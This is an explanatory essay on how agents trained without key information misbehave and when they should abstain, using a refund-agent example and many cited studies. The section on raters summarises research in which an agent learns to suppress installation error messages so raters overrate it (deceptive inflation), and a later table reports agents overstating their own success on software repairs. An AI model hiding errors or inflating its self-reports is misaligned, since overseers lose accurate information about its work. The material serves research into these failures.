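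Gui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *SeedPolicy* that a widely used robot policy got worse as they stacked more past frames into its input. They replaced the stack with a compact memory that the network learns to update at each step. On five real-robot tasks with ambiguous states, success rates rose from 10–18% to 26–60%. Some of that gain came from fewer misplaced grasps, so it overstates the effect of memory alone.

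### Four practical tests

Developers can start by searching past cases for near-identical inputs that called for different actions, as Lian and colleagues did with camera frames. For the refund agent, they would pair each request with its closest match and check the ledger to see whether the right decisions differed. If the messages contain no clue to the right decision, the decisions will differ in about 32% of pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A much lower figure would mean that the wording does contain a clue. Repeating the search on whole histories helps reveal history the agent isn't using, because any conflicts that disappear were only between single observations.

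The search for conflicts depends on how the software measures similarity. The software may treat two order records as identical even though they differ in one decisive digit that a policy could learn to read. Conflicts also appear when staff decided identical cases inconsistently, and then the problem is in the records.

One test is to have a skilled person do the agent's task with only the agent's inputs. Goloburda and colleagues did something similar when they had human annotators confirm that their vague questions could not be answered without clarification, and edit those that were still too clear. For an agent, it is best to show the person the latest observation first and then the full history. If the person succeeds only after seeing the history, it contains information the agent didn't use. If the latest observation is enough, the agent already had the information it needed, so the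 fault lies in the policy or its training.

A person's failure is weaker evidence, because a network may pick up statistical patterns in wording that people miss. The scoring also needs to account for base rates and outside knowledge. A person who approves every common refund request is right 80% of the time without having learned anything about the ledger, and a clerk who remembers the customer is using information the agent never had.

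One can also plot the error against the amount of training data. If the error is still falling, more data is helping. A flat curve is much harder to interpret. Young notes that the curve can look flat over any range that is practical to test, even when more data would eventually remove the uncertainty. The curve may also be flat because the network is too simple or the data comes from the wrong place. Even a curve that falls to zero can mislead, since a CoinRun agent can score perfectly on new levels as long as the coin stays at the end.

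Developers should not replace the error in this plot with disagreement among several copies of the network, a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty. When Young trained sets of eight copies on a version of the two-room problem, their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368. The copies had converged on the same hedged prediction, so their agreement did not show whether they had learned the answer.

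The most direct test is to add the suspected missing field, retrain, and see whether the error goes away. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) applies the same idea to whole environments. It compares an agent that has only the current observation with one that has perfect memory or the full state, keeping the learning algorithm and network size fixed. In Battleship, for example, the full state includes the ships' positions. A gain from perfect memory suggests that the agent wasn't using helpful information in its history, while a further gain from the full state suggests that the history lacked information the agent needed.

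This test can show that a field helps even when the field is incomplete. A ledger that listed only half of the counter refunds would lower the refund agent's cost from 20 to 10, since the agent would still pay the other half twice. If the cost did not change, the field might be irrelevant, or the agent might have had too few examples to learn its meaning. The developers must also make sure the field contains only what was known when the request arrived. If it includes a note that staff added weeks later, such as "duplicate, money recovered", the agent will avoid the error in the test but make it again when it returns to work.

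## How retraining on ambiguous cases makes behaviour worse

No policy update can bring the refund agent's average cost below 20, but several kinds can raise it. How this happens depends on whether the company trains the agent on reported errors, decisions by better-informed staff, estimates of future reward, people's ratings or automatic scores.

### Training on the errors people report

Suppose the refund agent pays every request of the common kind. Each month, auditors check its payments against the shops' ledgers and list the double payments. Nobody audits refusals, and a genuine customer the agent refuses may shop elsewhere. The company fine-tunes the agent on the auditors' list, where every example pairs the usual message with the action "refuse". The policy that best fits this list refuses everyone, which raises the average cost from 20 to 32.

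Adding examples of correct payments limits the damage. If a share *r* of the examples are labelled "refuse", an agent that learns to predict the label and draws its actions from the learned probabilities will refuse with probability *r*, and its expected cost is 20 + 12*r*. Equal numbers of both labels give a cost of 26, and even a random sample of requests, where *r* is 0.2, gives 22.4. If the agent always takes the more probable action instead, the cost stays at 20 until *r* passes one half and then jumps to 32.

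Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, measured how the training mix affects an assistant that decides at each point in a group conversation whether to speak. Speaking is right at about 13% of these points. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on decisions it had already got right, and varied the share of examples in which it spoke. Their main score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent and has a maximum of 1.

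| Share of "speak" examples in training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.536 |
| 13%, as in the test | 0.455 |
| 38% | 0.372 |
| 50% | 0.357 |

Training on the 50% mix made the model too ready to speak, though it could still tell moments that called for speaking from moments that didn't. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 64% of the time before fine-tuning and 66% after.

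The score fell by 0.081, almost half of the largest drop, even when the share of interventions in the training mix matched the share the assistant would meet in use. A higher share in training made the loss worse, but some of the loss has another cause. Mendi and Bent's claim that performance falls only when the training share is higher is therefore too strong.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model with a reward that penalized missed interventions but not unnecessary ones. Missed interventions fell from 58% to 16%, but the assistant spoke at 79% of the moments that called for silence, up from 23%. This was a single run with a penalty they had not tuned. Still, a company that penalizes its refund agent only for double payments should expect fewer of them but more errors of another kind.

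The company can avoid this harm by training on a random sample of requests, checking refusals as carefully as payments, and weighting each error by its cost. If it does this well, the agent goes back to paying everyone, at the original cost of 20.

### Averaging two right answers

Some training methods turn two correct actions into a third that is wrong in both situations. Suppose a robot learns to drive from recordings in which people steer around a pillar. Half the drivers were heading for a door on the left and half for a door on the right, but the robot's camera shows only the pillar. Write −1 for steering left, +1 for steering right and *a* for the robot's own choice. If training minimizes the average squared error, the quantity to minimize is

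½(*a* + 1)² + ½(*a* − 1)² = *a*² + 1

This is smallest at *a* = 0, so the robot drives straight into the pillar, although no driver did. If 80% of the drivers go left, the best fit is −0.6, a turn that may be too shallow to miss the pillar.

A refund agent that outputs an amount of money could fail in the same way. If the correct refund for an item priced at 100 is 100 for 80% of customers and 0 for the rest, training with squared error would teach the agent to send everyone 80. That is 20 too little for the customers who are owed a refund and 80 too much for the others.

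Developers can avoid the in-between action by having the network output a probability for each separate action. They then usually train it with cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the network gives less probability to the action the demonstrator took. The robot would go left half the time and right half the time, avoiding the pillar either way, but it would still head for the wrong door in half of its runs.

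Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that, for each observation, a network trained with cross-entropy learns the average of the demonstrator's action probabilities over all the situations that produce that observation. This holds if the network can represent every policy that uses only the learner's observations. Training therefore still averages, but it averages probabilities instead of movements.

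### Copying a teacher who sees more

The clerks in the refund example can read the ledger, so they paid the 80% of customers who were genuine and refused the other 20%. By the averaging rule, an agent that copies them without seeing the ledger learns to pay every customer with probability 0.8. Its expected cost is 22.4, which is higher than if it paid everyone. The agent also never learns to ask a colleague to check the ledger, because the clerks could read it themselves and never asked. Asking would cut the agent's expected cost to 8.

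Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the teacher's policy and the one the student learns the imitation gap. They illustrate it with a game that has several closed doors. The first door hides a reward of 1 and opens with a fixed code, which the player can discover by trial and error. The other doors need no code. One of them, chosen at random for each game, hides a reward of 2, and each of the rest hides a penalty of 2.

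With four doors, a teacher who knows the winning door opens it at once and scores 2 every time. The student cannot tell doors two, three and four apart, so it learns to open each of them one time in three. Its expected score is (2 − 2 − 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.67. With ten doors, it is about −1.56. A player who doesn't know the winning door does best by entering the code and scoring 1, but the teacher never demonstrates that.

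Further training with rewards may not fix the problem. The student no longer goes near the first door, so it would have to unlearn its habit and then find the whole code by chance. Weihs and colleagues conclude that in this game, starting with imitation and continuing with rewards is worse than using rewards alone.

Their other example is a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there, while the student sees only the neighboring positions. The student could walk in one direction and turn back if the goal was not there. But by copying the teacher, it learns to step left or right at random until it sees an end. If each end is ten steps away, the student takes 81 steps on average to see one, compared with nine if it walked in a straight line.

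Copying works better when the student can soon infer from its history what the teacher knows. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues study tasks where the student cannot match the teacher at first but may eventually work out the hidden facts from everything it has seen and done.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, give an upper limit on the loss. It depends on the decodability error at each step, which is the probability that the agent would be wrong if it guessed the most likely situation, averaged over the histories it meets. With the total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a student that draws a situation from its belief and does what the teacher would do there loses at most twice the sum of these errors over the task. The refund agent takes one step with a decodability error of 0.2, so the limit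 is 0.4. If a cost of 100 counts as a loss of 1, the agent's actual loss from copying the clerks is 0.224.

Song and colleagues also tested copying on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. The teacher had the simulator's exact state, while the student had the last three camera images. As they added random noise to the motors, copying became less competitive with learning directly from the images. In their theoretical model too, copying is competitive when movements are predictable, but randomness can leave an error that more copying can't remove. A teacher trained with extra motor noise was sometimes better to copy. They suggest that such a teacher acts more similarly in similar situations, so confusing those situations does the student less harm.

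Several methods reduce the gap. Weihs and colleagues train an auxiliary network to copy the teacher from the student's observations. Where that network succeeds, the student imitates the teacher, and elsewhere it learns mainly from rewards. In *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2021) adjust the teacher until copying it gives the student the highest reward. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) and *RAIL* (2026) restrict the teacher during its own training to information the student can also recover.

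A clerk deciding without the ledger would have to pay everyone or ask a colleague, and the agent could copy either policy. These methods can make the demonstrations useful again, including demonstrations of asking, but they do not give the agent the missing fact.

The problem also arises when a language model learns from a copy of itself that has the solution in its prompt. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines partial answers in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model had gone wrong. The copy recovered the correct answer in 77% of cases when given the solution and 32% when given unrelated text instead, compared with 37% for the student. The paper proves that the student's best fit is again an average taken over the solutions that might accompany the text it sees. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) warns that such training can favor shortcuts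 that only a teacher with the solution can use.

In mathematics, a more capable student could work out much of what its teacher was given, because a problem usually determines its solution. But no increase in capability would let the refund agent work out the ledger entry.

A different failure, called causal confusion, occurs when a learner relies on something that accompanies the teacher's decision but isn't a reason for it. Suppose the clerks open a "refusal" form shortly before they refuse a customer, and the form appears in the training records. The agent could learn to refuse only when the form is open, and then never refuse once it works alone, because nobody opens the form. This could happen even if the agent could see the ledger. *Feedback In Imitation Learning* attributes such failures to features that predict the teacher's decisions well but change once the learner acts for itself,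 and shows that a simulator can often help.

A hidden influence can also distort the demonstrations. AIhub's *causal confounds in sequential decision making* (2022) describes a drone pilot who tries to fly straight but swerves in a steady wind. A learner that ignores the wind may copy the swerves, and the wind then pushes it further off course. The clerks' decisions contain no such errors, and copying them fails only because the agent lacks the ledger.

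### Learning values from observations that mix situations

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a *value*, the total reward an agent can expect from a given point onward. One of the simplest, TD(0), updates its estimate after every step, moving it toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for whatever comes next. If each observation revealed the situation, the estimates would converge on the true values. Singh and colleagues worked out what happens when it does not. For a fixed policy, TD(0) settles on the solution of

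*V*(*o*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *o*) × [*R*(*s*) + γ Σₒ′ P(*o′* | *s*) *V*(*o′*)]

Here P(*s* | *o*) is the long-run fraction of the time that the agent is in situation *s* when it observes *o*, *R*(*s*) is the average reward in that situation under the policy, and γ is the discount factor. The last term causes the problem because it uses one value, *V*(*o′*), for the next observation, even when the agent's current position determines which of several situations will produce that observation.

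Singh and colleagues give an example that can be pictured as two rooms, each leading to its own corridor. The corridors look identical, but one ends in a reward of 2 and the other in nothing. Without discounting or later rewards, the rooms are worth 2 and 0. If the agent visits both equally often, TD(0) assigns a value of 1 to the shared corridor view and therefore to each room. The agent then learns no reason to prefer either room, even though it can tell them apart.

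In tasks that end, averaging the total reward from complete attempts solves this problem because each room then gets credit for its own outcome. Letting the agent remember the room also solves it. With either method, an agent placed directly in a corridor still couldn't tell which corridor it was in.

Q-learning estimates a value for each action and then favors the action with the highest estimate. In an ordinary Markov decision process, it converges on the right values whatever the agent does while learning, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. With aliased observations, this guarantee disappears. Singh and colleagues prove that, for a fixed learning policy that keeps trying every action, Q-learning settles on

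*Q*(*o*, *a*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *o*, *a*) × [*R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σₒ′ P(*o′* | *s*, *a*) maxₐ′ *Q*(*o′*, *a′*)]

The weights P(*s* | *o*, *a*) depend on the policy the agent follows while learning, because the agent's choices affect how often it reaches each situation.

The effect is easy to calculate for their two look-alike situations. A is right in the first, B is right in the second, and only the right action moves the agent from one to the other. An agent that chooses A 70% of the time leaves the first situation quickly and the second slowly, so it spends 70% of its time where B is right. On average, B therefore earns 0.4 and A loses 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learned values are as follows.

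| Share of A while learning | Learned value of A | Learned value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 3.2 |

After learning while choosing A 70% of the time, the agent would switch to always choosing B and expect a total of 4. It would get −8 or −10, depending on where it started. Its random choices before the switch averaged −0.16 per step, or −1.6 in total, so acting on the learned values would make it much worse off. If it kept learning while choosing mostly B, its preference would reverse.

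This mechanism matters most for methods that build one estimate on another. Mendi and Bent used an alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several complete answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. GRPO avoids the errors that come from chaining estimates, but the model learns nothing from a prompt if every sampled answer earns the same reward. In their first runs, this happened in about 15 of every 16 groups, including cases where the model was confidently wrong. Similarly, if an agent never tried asking the clerk, GRPO would have no example of asking to compare with the agent's other actions.

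### Raters who see only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of outputs or task records, and developers train the model to produce what the raters prefer. The raters may lack important facts that the agent has. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this case using an example in which an agent installs software and the rater sees only the log.

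In one example, an agent must install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics chips. It can install CUDA normally, skip it, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the agent may have skipped the installation, or the installation may have failed with its errors suppressed. A rater who assumes the agent skipped the installation will rate this log above one that shows an error, so the agent learns to suppress errors.

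Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, standard training favors the policy that raters believe earns the highest reward. They prove that when this policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal one does not look best to the raters, the learned policy must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification*, or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better to raters than the optimal one does, and they overestimate its results by more on average. In overjustification, the policy reduces raters' underestimates but makes the real result worse. For example, an agent might fill the log with unwanted detail just to prove that an installation succeeded. The proof assumes that the situation fully determines what the rater sees.

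The same can happen with the refund agent. Suppose it asks the clerk every time, at a cost of 8, and its raters see the conversations but not the ledger. If they believe that only 5% of these customers have already had a refund, they will estimate that paying everyone costs 5 and rate it above asking. Training on their ratings then teaches the agent to pay everyone without asking, and the true cost rises from 8 to 20. This is deceptive inflation by the definition above, although the agent hides nothing and does not know what the ledger contains.

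Lang and colleagues suggest that developers model what raters can see and believe. They tested this with simulated raters in four versions of their software examples. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the raters' limited view found it in three of the four. They attribute one of those three successes to luck because, according to their theory, the ratings did not contain enough information to identify the best policy.

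In the version that failed, the agent kept suppressing errors. A successful CUDA installation looks the same to the rater with or without the command that suppresses errors, so no number of ratings can show how much the rater would mind that command. Where the ratings do contain enough information, Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred reward. They also mention giving raters the full facts for some cases, or letting them question the agent about what happened. For the refund agent, only the full facts would help, because it could not answer questions about the ledger.

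### Rewards that never pay for declining

Automatic scoring can discourage an agent from admitting that it lacks information. Suppose the refund agent scores 1 for the right decision, 0 for the wrong one and 0 for declining to decide. Paying the refund then scores 0.8 on average, refusing it scores 0.2 and declining to decide scores 0. A guess therefore never scores worse than declining, however unlikely it is to be right.

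Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured what such scoring does to language models. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with definite answers. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable problems, such as ones missing a necessary number. All four declined less often than before training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of unanswerable word problems it declined fell from 30% to 8%.

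They repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. These are the results for the same model.

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Declines unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Declines unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Correct on grade-school mathematics | 90% | 85% |
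| Correct on a mixed mathematics set | 72% | 72% |
| Correct on a 2023 competition | 57% | 50% |

After the change, the models declined far more often than they had before the ordinary training, but they gave somewhat fewer correct answers. The smallest model barely responded to the 10% mix and needed 30%. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the training data. About 13% of the altered problems that Shi and colleagues checked had not become properly unanswerable, so the reward may have taught the models to decline a few problems they could have solved. The 99% figure should also be read with caution because all the answerable tests were in mathematics. A model that declined every factual question, including easy ones, would have scored 100% on the factual test.

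*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a wider range of cases. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, including some with missing details, false premises or no known answer. A language model judged whether each reply declined, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample. The researchers compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. On questions that they should have declined, the reasoning models declined 24% less often on average. Letting one of them reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not make it decline more often, and on one dataset it declined less often.

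Two released models may differ in more than their rewards, so Kirichenko and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. The models mostly got better at declining to answer during the early stages, when they learned from example replies and from preferences between replies. They got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. But for questions with missing context, the kind closest to the refund case, declining had already dropped sharply while the models were learning from example replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those examples contained few such questions. If so, changing the reward alone would not address the whole problem.

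Newer open models show the same pattern. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning versions did worse at declining to answer than at answering, whereas the ordinary versions did better at declining. The reasoning versions also declined less reliably than people given a sample of the same questions. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

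Models that fail to decline a problem have often detected that information is missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the reasoning models needed no more than about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify what was missing. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of five models. By the end of the reasoning, it distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy for most of the models. Yet the weakest of the five declined only 17% of unanswerable problems, and the strongest 54%. When Liu and colleagues monitored this signal and prompted the models to decline, the rates rose to 61% and 78%.

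These models already had what they needed to decline correctly, so retraining can fix the fault. Several teams have done this by changing the reward. Tsvilodub and colleagues penalized reasoning that continued after the model had determined whether information was missing, which raised performance on unanswerable questions by 14.7% on average. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, rewarded a small model for declining and for naming the missing information, and it still performed strongly on answerable questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

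### What is proved, measured and inferred

The results on averaging, on TD(0) and Q-learning, and on raters with a limited view are theorems, but real training only roughly meets their assumptions. No network can represent every possible policy, agents usually change how they explore as they learn, and what a rater sees may depend partly on chance.

Shi and colleagues give the cleanest evidence that models decline to answer less often after reinforcement fine-tuning, because they tested the same models before and after training. Their test problems differ from the refund case in that a careful reader can see when a mathematics problem lacks a number, whereas nothing in a refund request reveals that a ledger exists. The agent would have to learn from its training or instructions that such requests are ambiguous.

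The claim that retraining on reported errors would push the refund agent toward refusing everyone is an inference from the arithmetic above and from *Why2Speak*, where the assistant could read the whole conversation up to the moment it had to judge. None of these studies retrained an agent on reported errors caused by a fact it could not see and then measured the total harm from its errors, including those nobody reported.

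## When an agent should decline to decide

The refund agent can cut the cost of the common request from 20 to 8 without learning anything about the ledger, if the company lets it abstain and leave some decisions to staff. Suppose putting a request in the staff queue costs 8, no matter who takes it over. That cost covers everything that happens afterward, including staff time, the customer's wait and the occasional mistake.

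### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when to decline comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Worn print and noise in the equipment made some characters hard to identify. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) assigned a penalty to each possible outcome and looked for the system with the lowest expected penalty.

The same calculation works for refunds. Let *p* now be the probability that a shop has already paid, given everything the agent has seen. The expected cost is 100*p* for paying, 40 × (1 − *p*) for refusing, and 8 for declining. Paying is cheaper than declining when 100*p* < 8, or *p* < 0.08. Refusing is cheaper than declining when 40 × (1 − *p*) < 8, or *p* > 0.80. The agent should decline when *p* is between 0.08 and 0.80.

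The common request has a *p* of 0.2, so the agent should decline it. If the agent asked whether the customer has been to a shop, *p* would rise to 0.6 after a "yes" or fall to 0.1 after a "no". Both values lie inside the band, so the agent would decline either way and has no reason to ask.

If declining costs *d*, the agent should pay when *p* is below *d*/100 and refuse when *p* is above 1 − *d*/40. A higher fee raises the first threshold and lowers the second, which narrows the range of *p* in which the agent should decline.

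| Fee for declining | Pay if *p* is below | Refuse if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 28.6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The width of the band is 1 − *d*/100 − *d*/40, or 1 − 0.035*d*, which reaches zero at a fee of about 28.6. The cheaper of paying and refusing never costs more than about 28.6 on average, so at a higher fee guessing is always cheaper than declining. For the common request, declining stops being worthwhile once the fee passes 20.

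Textbooks usually give the rule for the case where every error costs 1. With two possible answers and a fee of *c* for declining, the system answers only if one of them has a probability above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need the exact probability, only where it falls relative to the thresholds. The refund agent should decline at both 0.3 and 0.6, so confusing the two does no harm, but estimating 0.05 when the true probability is 0.2 leads to the wrong decision because the threshold of 0.08 lies between them.

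### Coverage and the risk-coverage curve

A system's coverage is the share of cases it decides, and its selective risk is its average loss on those cases. If the system declines its least certain cases first, its selective risk will usually fall as coverage falls. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

This curve is flat for the common refund request because every such request has the same *p*, so the agent has no reason to decline one before another. If it declines half of them at random and pays the rest, the ones it pays still cost 20 each on average. Declining saves money here only because sending a request to the queue costs less than guessing.

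*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures how far a system's curve falls short of an ideal one, and counts irreducible uncertainty as one source of the gap. An ideal selector would decline the 20% of customers who already have their money and pay the other 80%, without making a wrong decision. The refund agent cannot get close to this by ranking its requests better, because it has no information that distinguishes the two groups.

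The question about visiting a shop affects the shape of the curve. One customer in five answers "yes", and refusing these customers costs an average of 16 each. The rest answer "no", and paying them costs 10 each. If asking is free, the company has these options.

| Requests the agent decides | Coverage | Average cost of those decided | Average cost of all, fee of 8 | Average cost of all, fee of 12 |
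|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Only after a "no" | 80% | 10 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| None | 0% | none decided | 8 | 12 |

At a fee of 8, the agent should still decline everything. At a fee of 12, it does best by paying after a "no" and declining after a "yes". The curve is the same at both fees, but the fee determines which point on it is best.

A company may not know how much it costs when the agent declines a case. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes two alternatives that Pietraszek proposed in 2005. The company can set a maximum error cost and have the agent decline as few cases as possible while staying within it, or set a maximum number of declined cases and make the error cost as low as possible. The second option suits a company whose experts can handle only a limited number of cases. If the clerks can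 take one refund request in five, they should get the requests from customers who answered "yes", because those are the most expensive for the agent to decide.

### Selective classification with guarantees

Chow's rule minimizes an average, but some uses call for a firm limit on mistakes. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the strictest limit, a classifier that is never wrong on the cases it decides. They assume that one rule in a known set of candidates gives the right answer for every input. The learner keeps every candidate that fits all its training examples. It decides a new case only when all the remaining candidates give the same answer, which must be right because the correct rule is among them.

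If the set of candidates is finite, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of declined cases is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. Infinite sets are harder. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for straight-line boundaries, the simplest common case, some distributions of inputs force an error-free learner to decline everything. The learner can decide many more cases when the inputs form a limited number of bell-shaped clusters.

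The assumption fails when one input has two right answers. A rule gives one answer per input, so if the training data marks the common refund request both "pay" and "refuse", no candidate rule fits and the learner has none left to consult. Worse, a small sample may contain only genuine customers. Every remaining rule then gives the answer "pay", and the learner decides with complete certainty but will be wrong for one customer in five. With ten examples of the common request, the chance of this is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. El-Yaniv and Wiener themselves write that error-free learning makes little sense when the data is noisy.

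A weaker guarantee is still possible. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to use a sample of cases with known answers to choose which cases a trained network should decline, so that, with high probability, its error rate on the rest stays below a set maximum. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while the network decided almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.

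This method can use a rule that is sometimes wrong, as long as new cases resemble the sample. It can also meet its target by declining many cases. Paying the common refund request is wrong 20% of the time, so an agent with a 2% error limit must decline every such request.

However, the guarantee covers the average over all decided cases, so an agent can meet it while often being wrong about a small ambiguous group. Suppose common refund requests make up 5% of the cases the agent decides, and it decides all the others correctly. If it pays all these requests, it will keep paying one in five of these customers twice, but its overall error rate will be only 1%, within the 2% limit. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds that such guarantees hold for a single target fixed in advance. A developer who tries several targets and keeps the most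 attractive result cannot rely on the stated probability.

### "Knows what it knows" learning

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) apply a similar standard to a program that learns as it works. Inputs arrive one at a time, in any order, and the learner must either give an accurate answer or reply "I don't know". After an "I don't know", it observes the outcome. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a small limit. The number of "I don't know" replies must also be limited, or the learner could avoid errors by never answering.

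Their example is a bar where one patron always starts a fight unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner doesn't know who either person is and wants to predict which evenings will end in a fight. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorizes the result for each group may have to say "I don't know" once for each. But an owner can instead list the 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, and decline to predict only when the remaining pairs lead to different predictions. Each time the owner declines, the evening's outcome rules out at least one pair, so the owner declines at most 89 times.

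*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes this framework as a case in which errors carry an infinite penalty and declining carries a finite one. In the refund example, infinite penalties for errors would push the thresholds to 0 and 1, so the agent would decide only when it was certain.

Li and colleagues also assume that the true rule is among the learner's candidates, which isn't the case for the common refund request. Their simplest algorithm says "I don't know" the first time it sees an input, records the answer and repeats it from then on, so it never declines the same request twice. If the first customer is genuine, as 80% are, the algorithm pays every later one, at an average cost of 20. If the first customer already has the money, it refuses every later one, at an average cost of 32.

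Another of their algorithms does handle chance. It estimates how often a biased coin lands heads, and declines to answer until it has seen enough tosses. To be within ε of the true probability, with at most a probability δ of being further off, it needs

ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

tosses. The refund agent can treat each request as a toss, once someone has checked it against the ledger. Its *p* of 0.2 lies 0.12 above the lower threshold and much further from the upper one, so an estimate within 0.12 is good enough. For 95% confidence, that takes 129 checked requests.

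After those 129, the algorithm stops returning "I don't know" because it has learned the odds, which was its task. The agent then applies Chow's rule to the estimate of about 0.2 and declines to decide. A low count of "I don't know" replies therefore doesn't show whether the agent should be deciding cases.

### When the probability is wrong

Chow's rule depends on *p*, and training can leave an agent with a badly wrong estimate of it. Suppose the company trains the refund agent on 1,000 common requests from a period when the shops rarely gave refunds at the counter, and only 20 of these customers had already been paid. The agent learns a *p* of 0.02. It expects paying to cost 2, which is less than the fee of 8, so it pays everyone at a true cost of 20 and never declines to decide. The same happens whenever fewer than 8% of the customers in the training data had already been paid. Training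 on the auditors' list of double payments pushes *p* above 0.80 and causes the opposite error.

A novelty check catches neither mistake. The agent also cannot find the error by examining its own confidence, because that confidence came from the same unrepresentative examples.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a related method that picks two thresholds on the model's score by minimizing total loss on past cases, so the score need not be an accurate probability. If those past cases include the ledger entries, the method would show that declining the common request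 gives the lowest loss, even if the agent's score for it was far too low. The method needs a representative sample with correct outcomes, which the agent's training lacked.

### How well calibrated language models are

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the results, so answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a system useful for sorting cases, because an agent that reports 0.2 for every common refund request can be as perfectly calibrated as one that reads the ledger and reports 0 or 1.

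Developers can ask a language model to state its confidence in words or numbers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models this way on several sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions, and all but the smallest model were underconfident on two of the easier sets.

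The LifeEval test comes close to pure irreducible uncertainty. The model learns a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the true probability. The five reasoning models were 53.5% confident on average, against a true probability of 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models were 66.5% confident, against 52.8%. So some models can state accurate odds for an outcome that nobody could predict. The task was easier because the question makes the uncertainty obvious and life expectancy is public knowledge, unlike the share of customers a shop has already refunded.

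ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, included 50 multiple-choice questions that a model could not answer from what it had, such as the color of a particular street kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models recognized that they were guessing. They usually reported 25%, the odds of a blind guess among four options, and were right somewhat more often than that. Over all 200 questions the results varied widely. Five of the 15 models got worse scores than a system that guesses at random and always reports 25%, while the best two did about as well as the single human tester.

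Agents do worse on long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software repairs, then review the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

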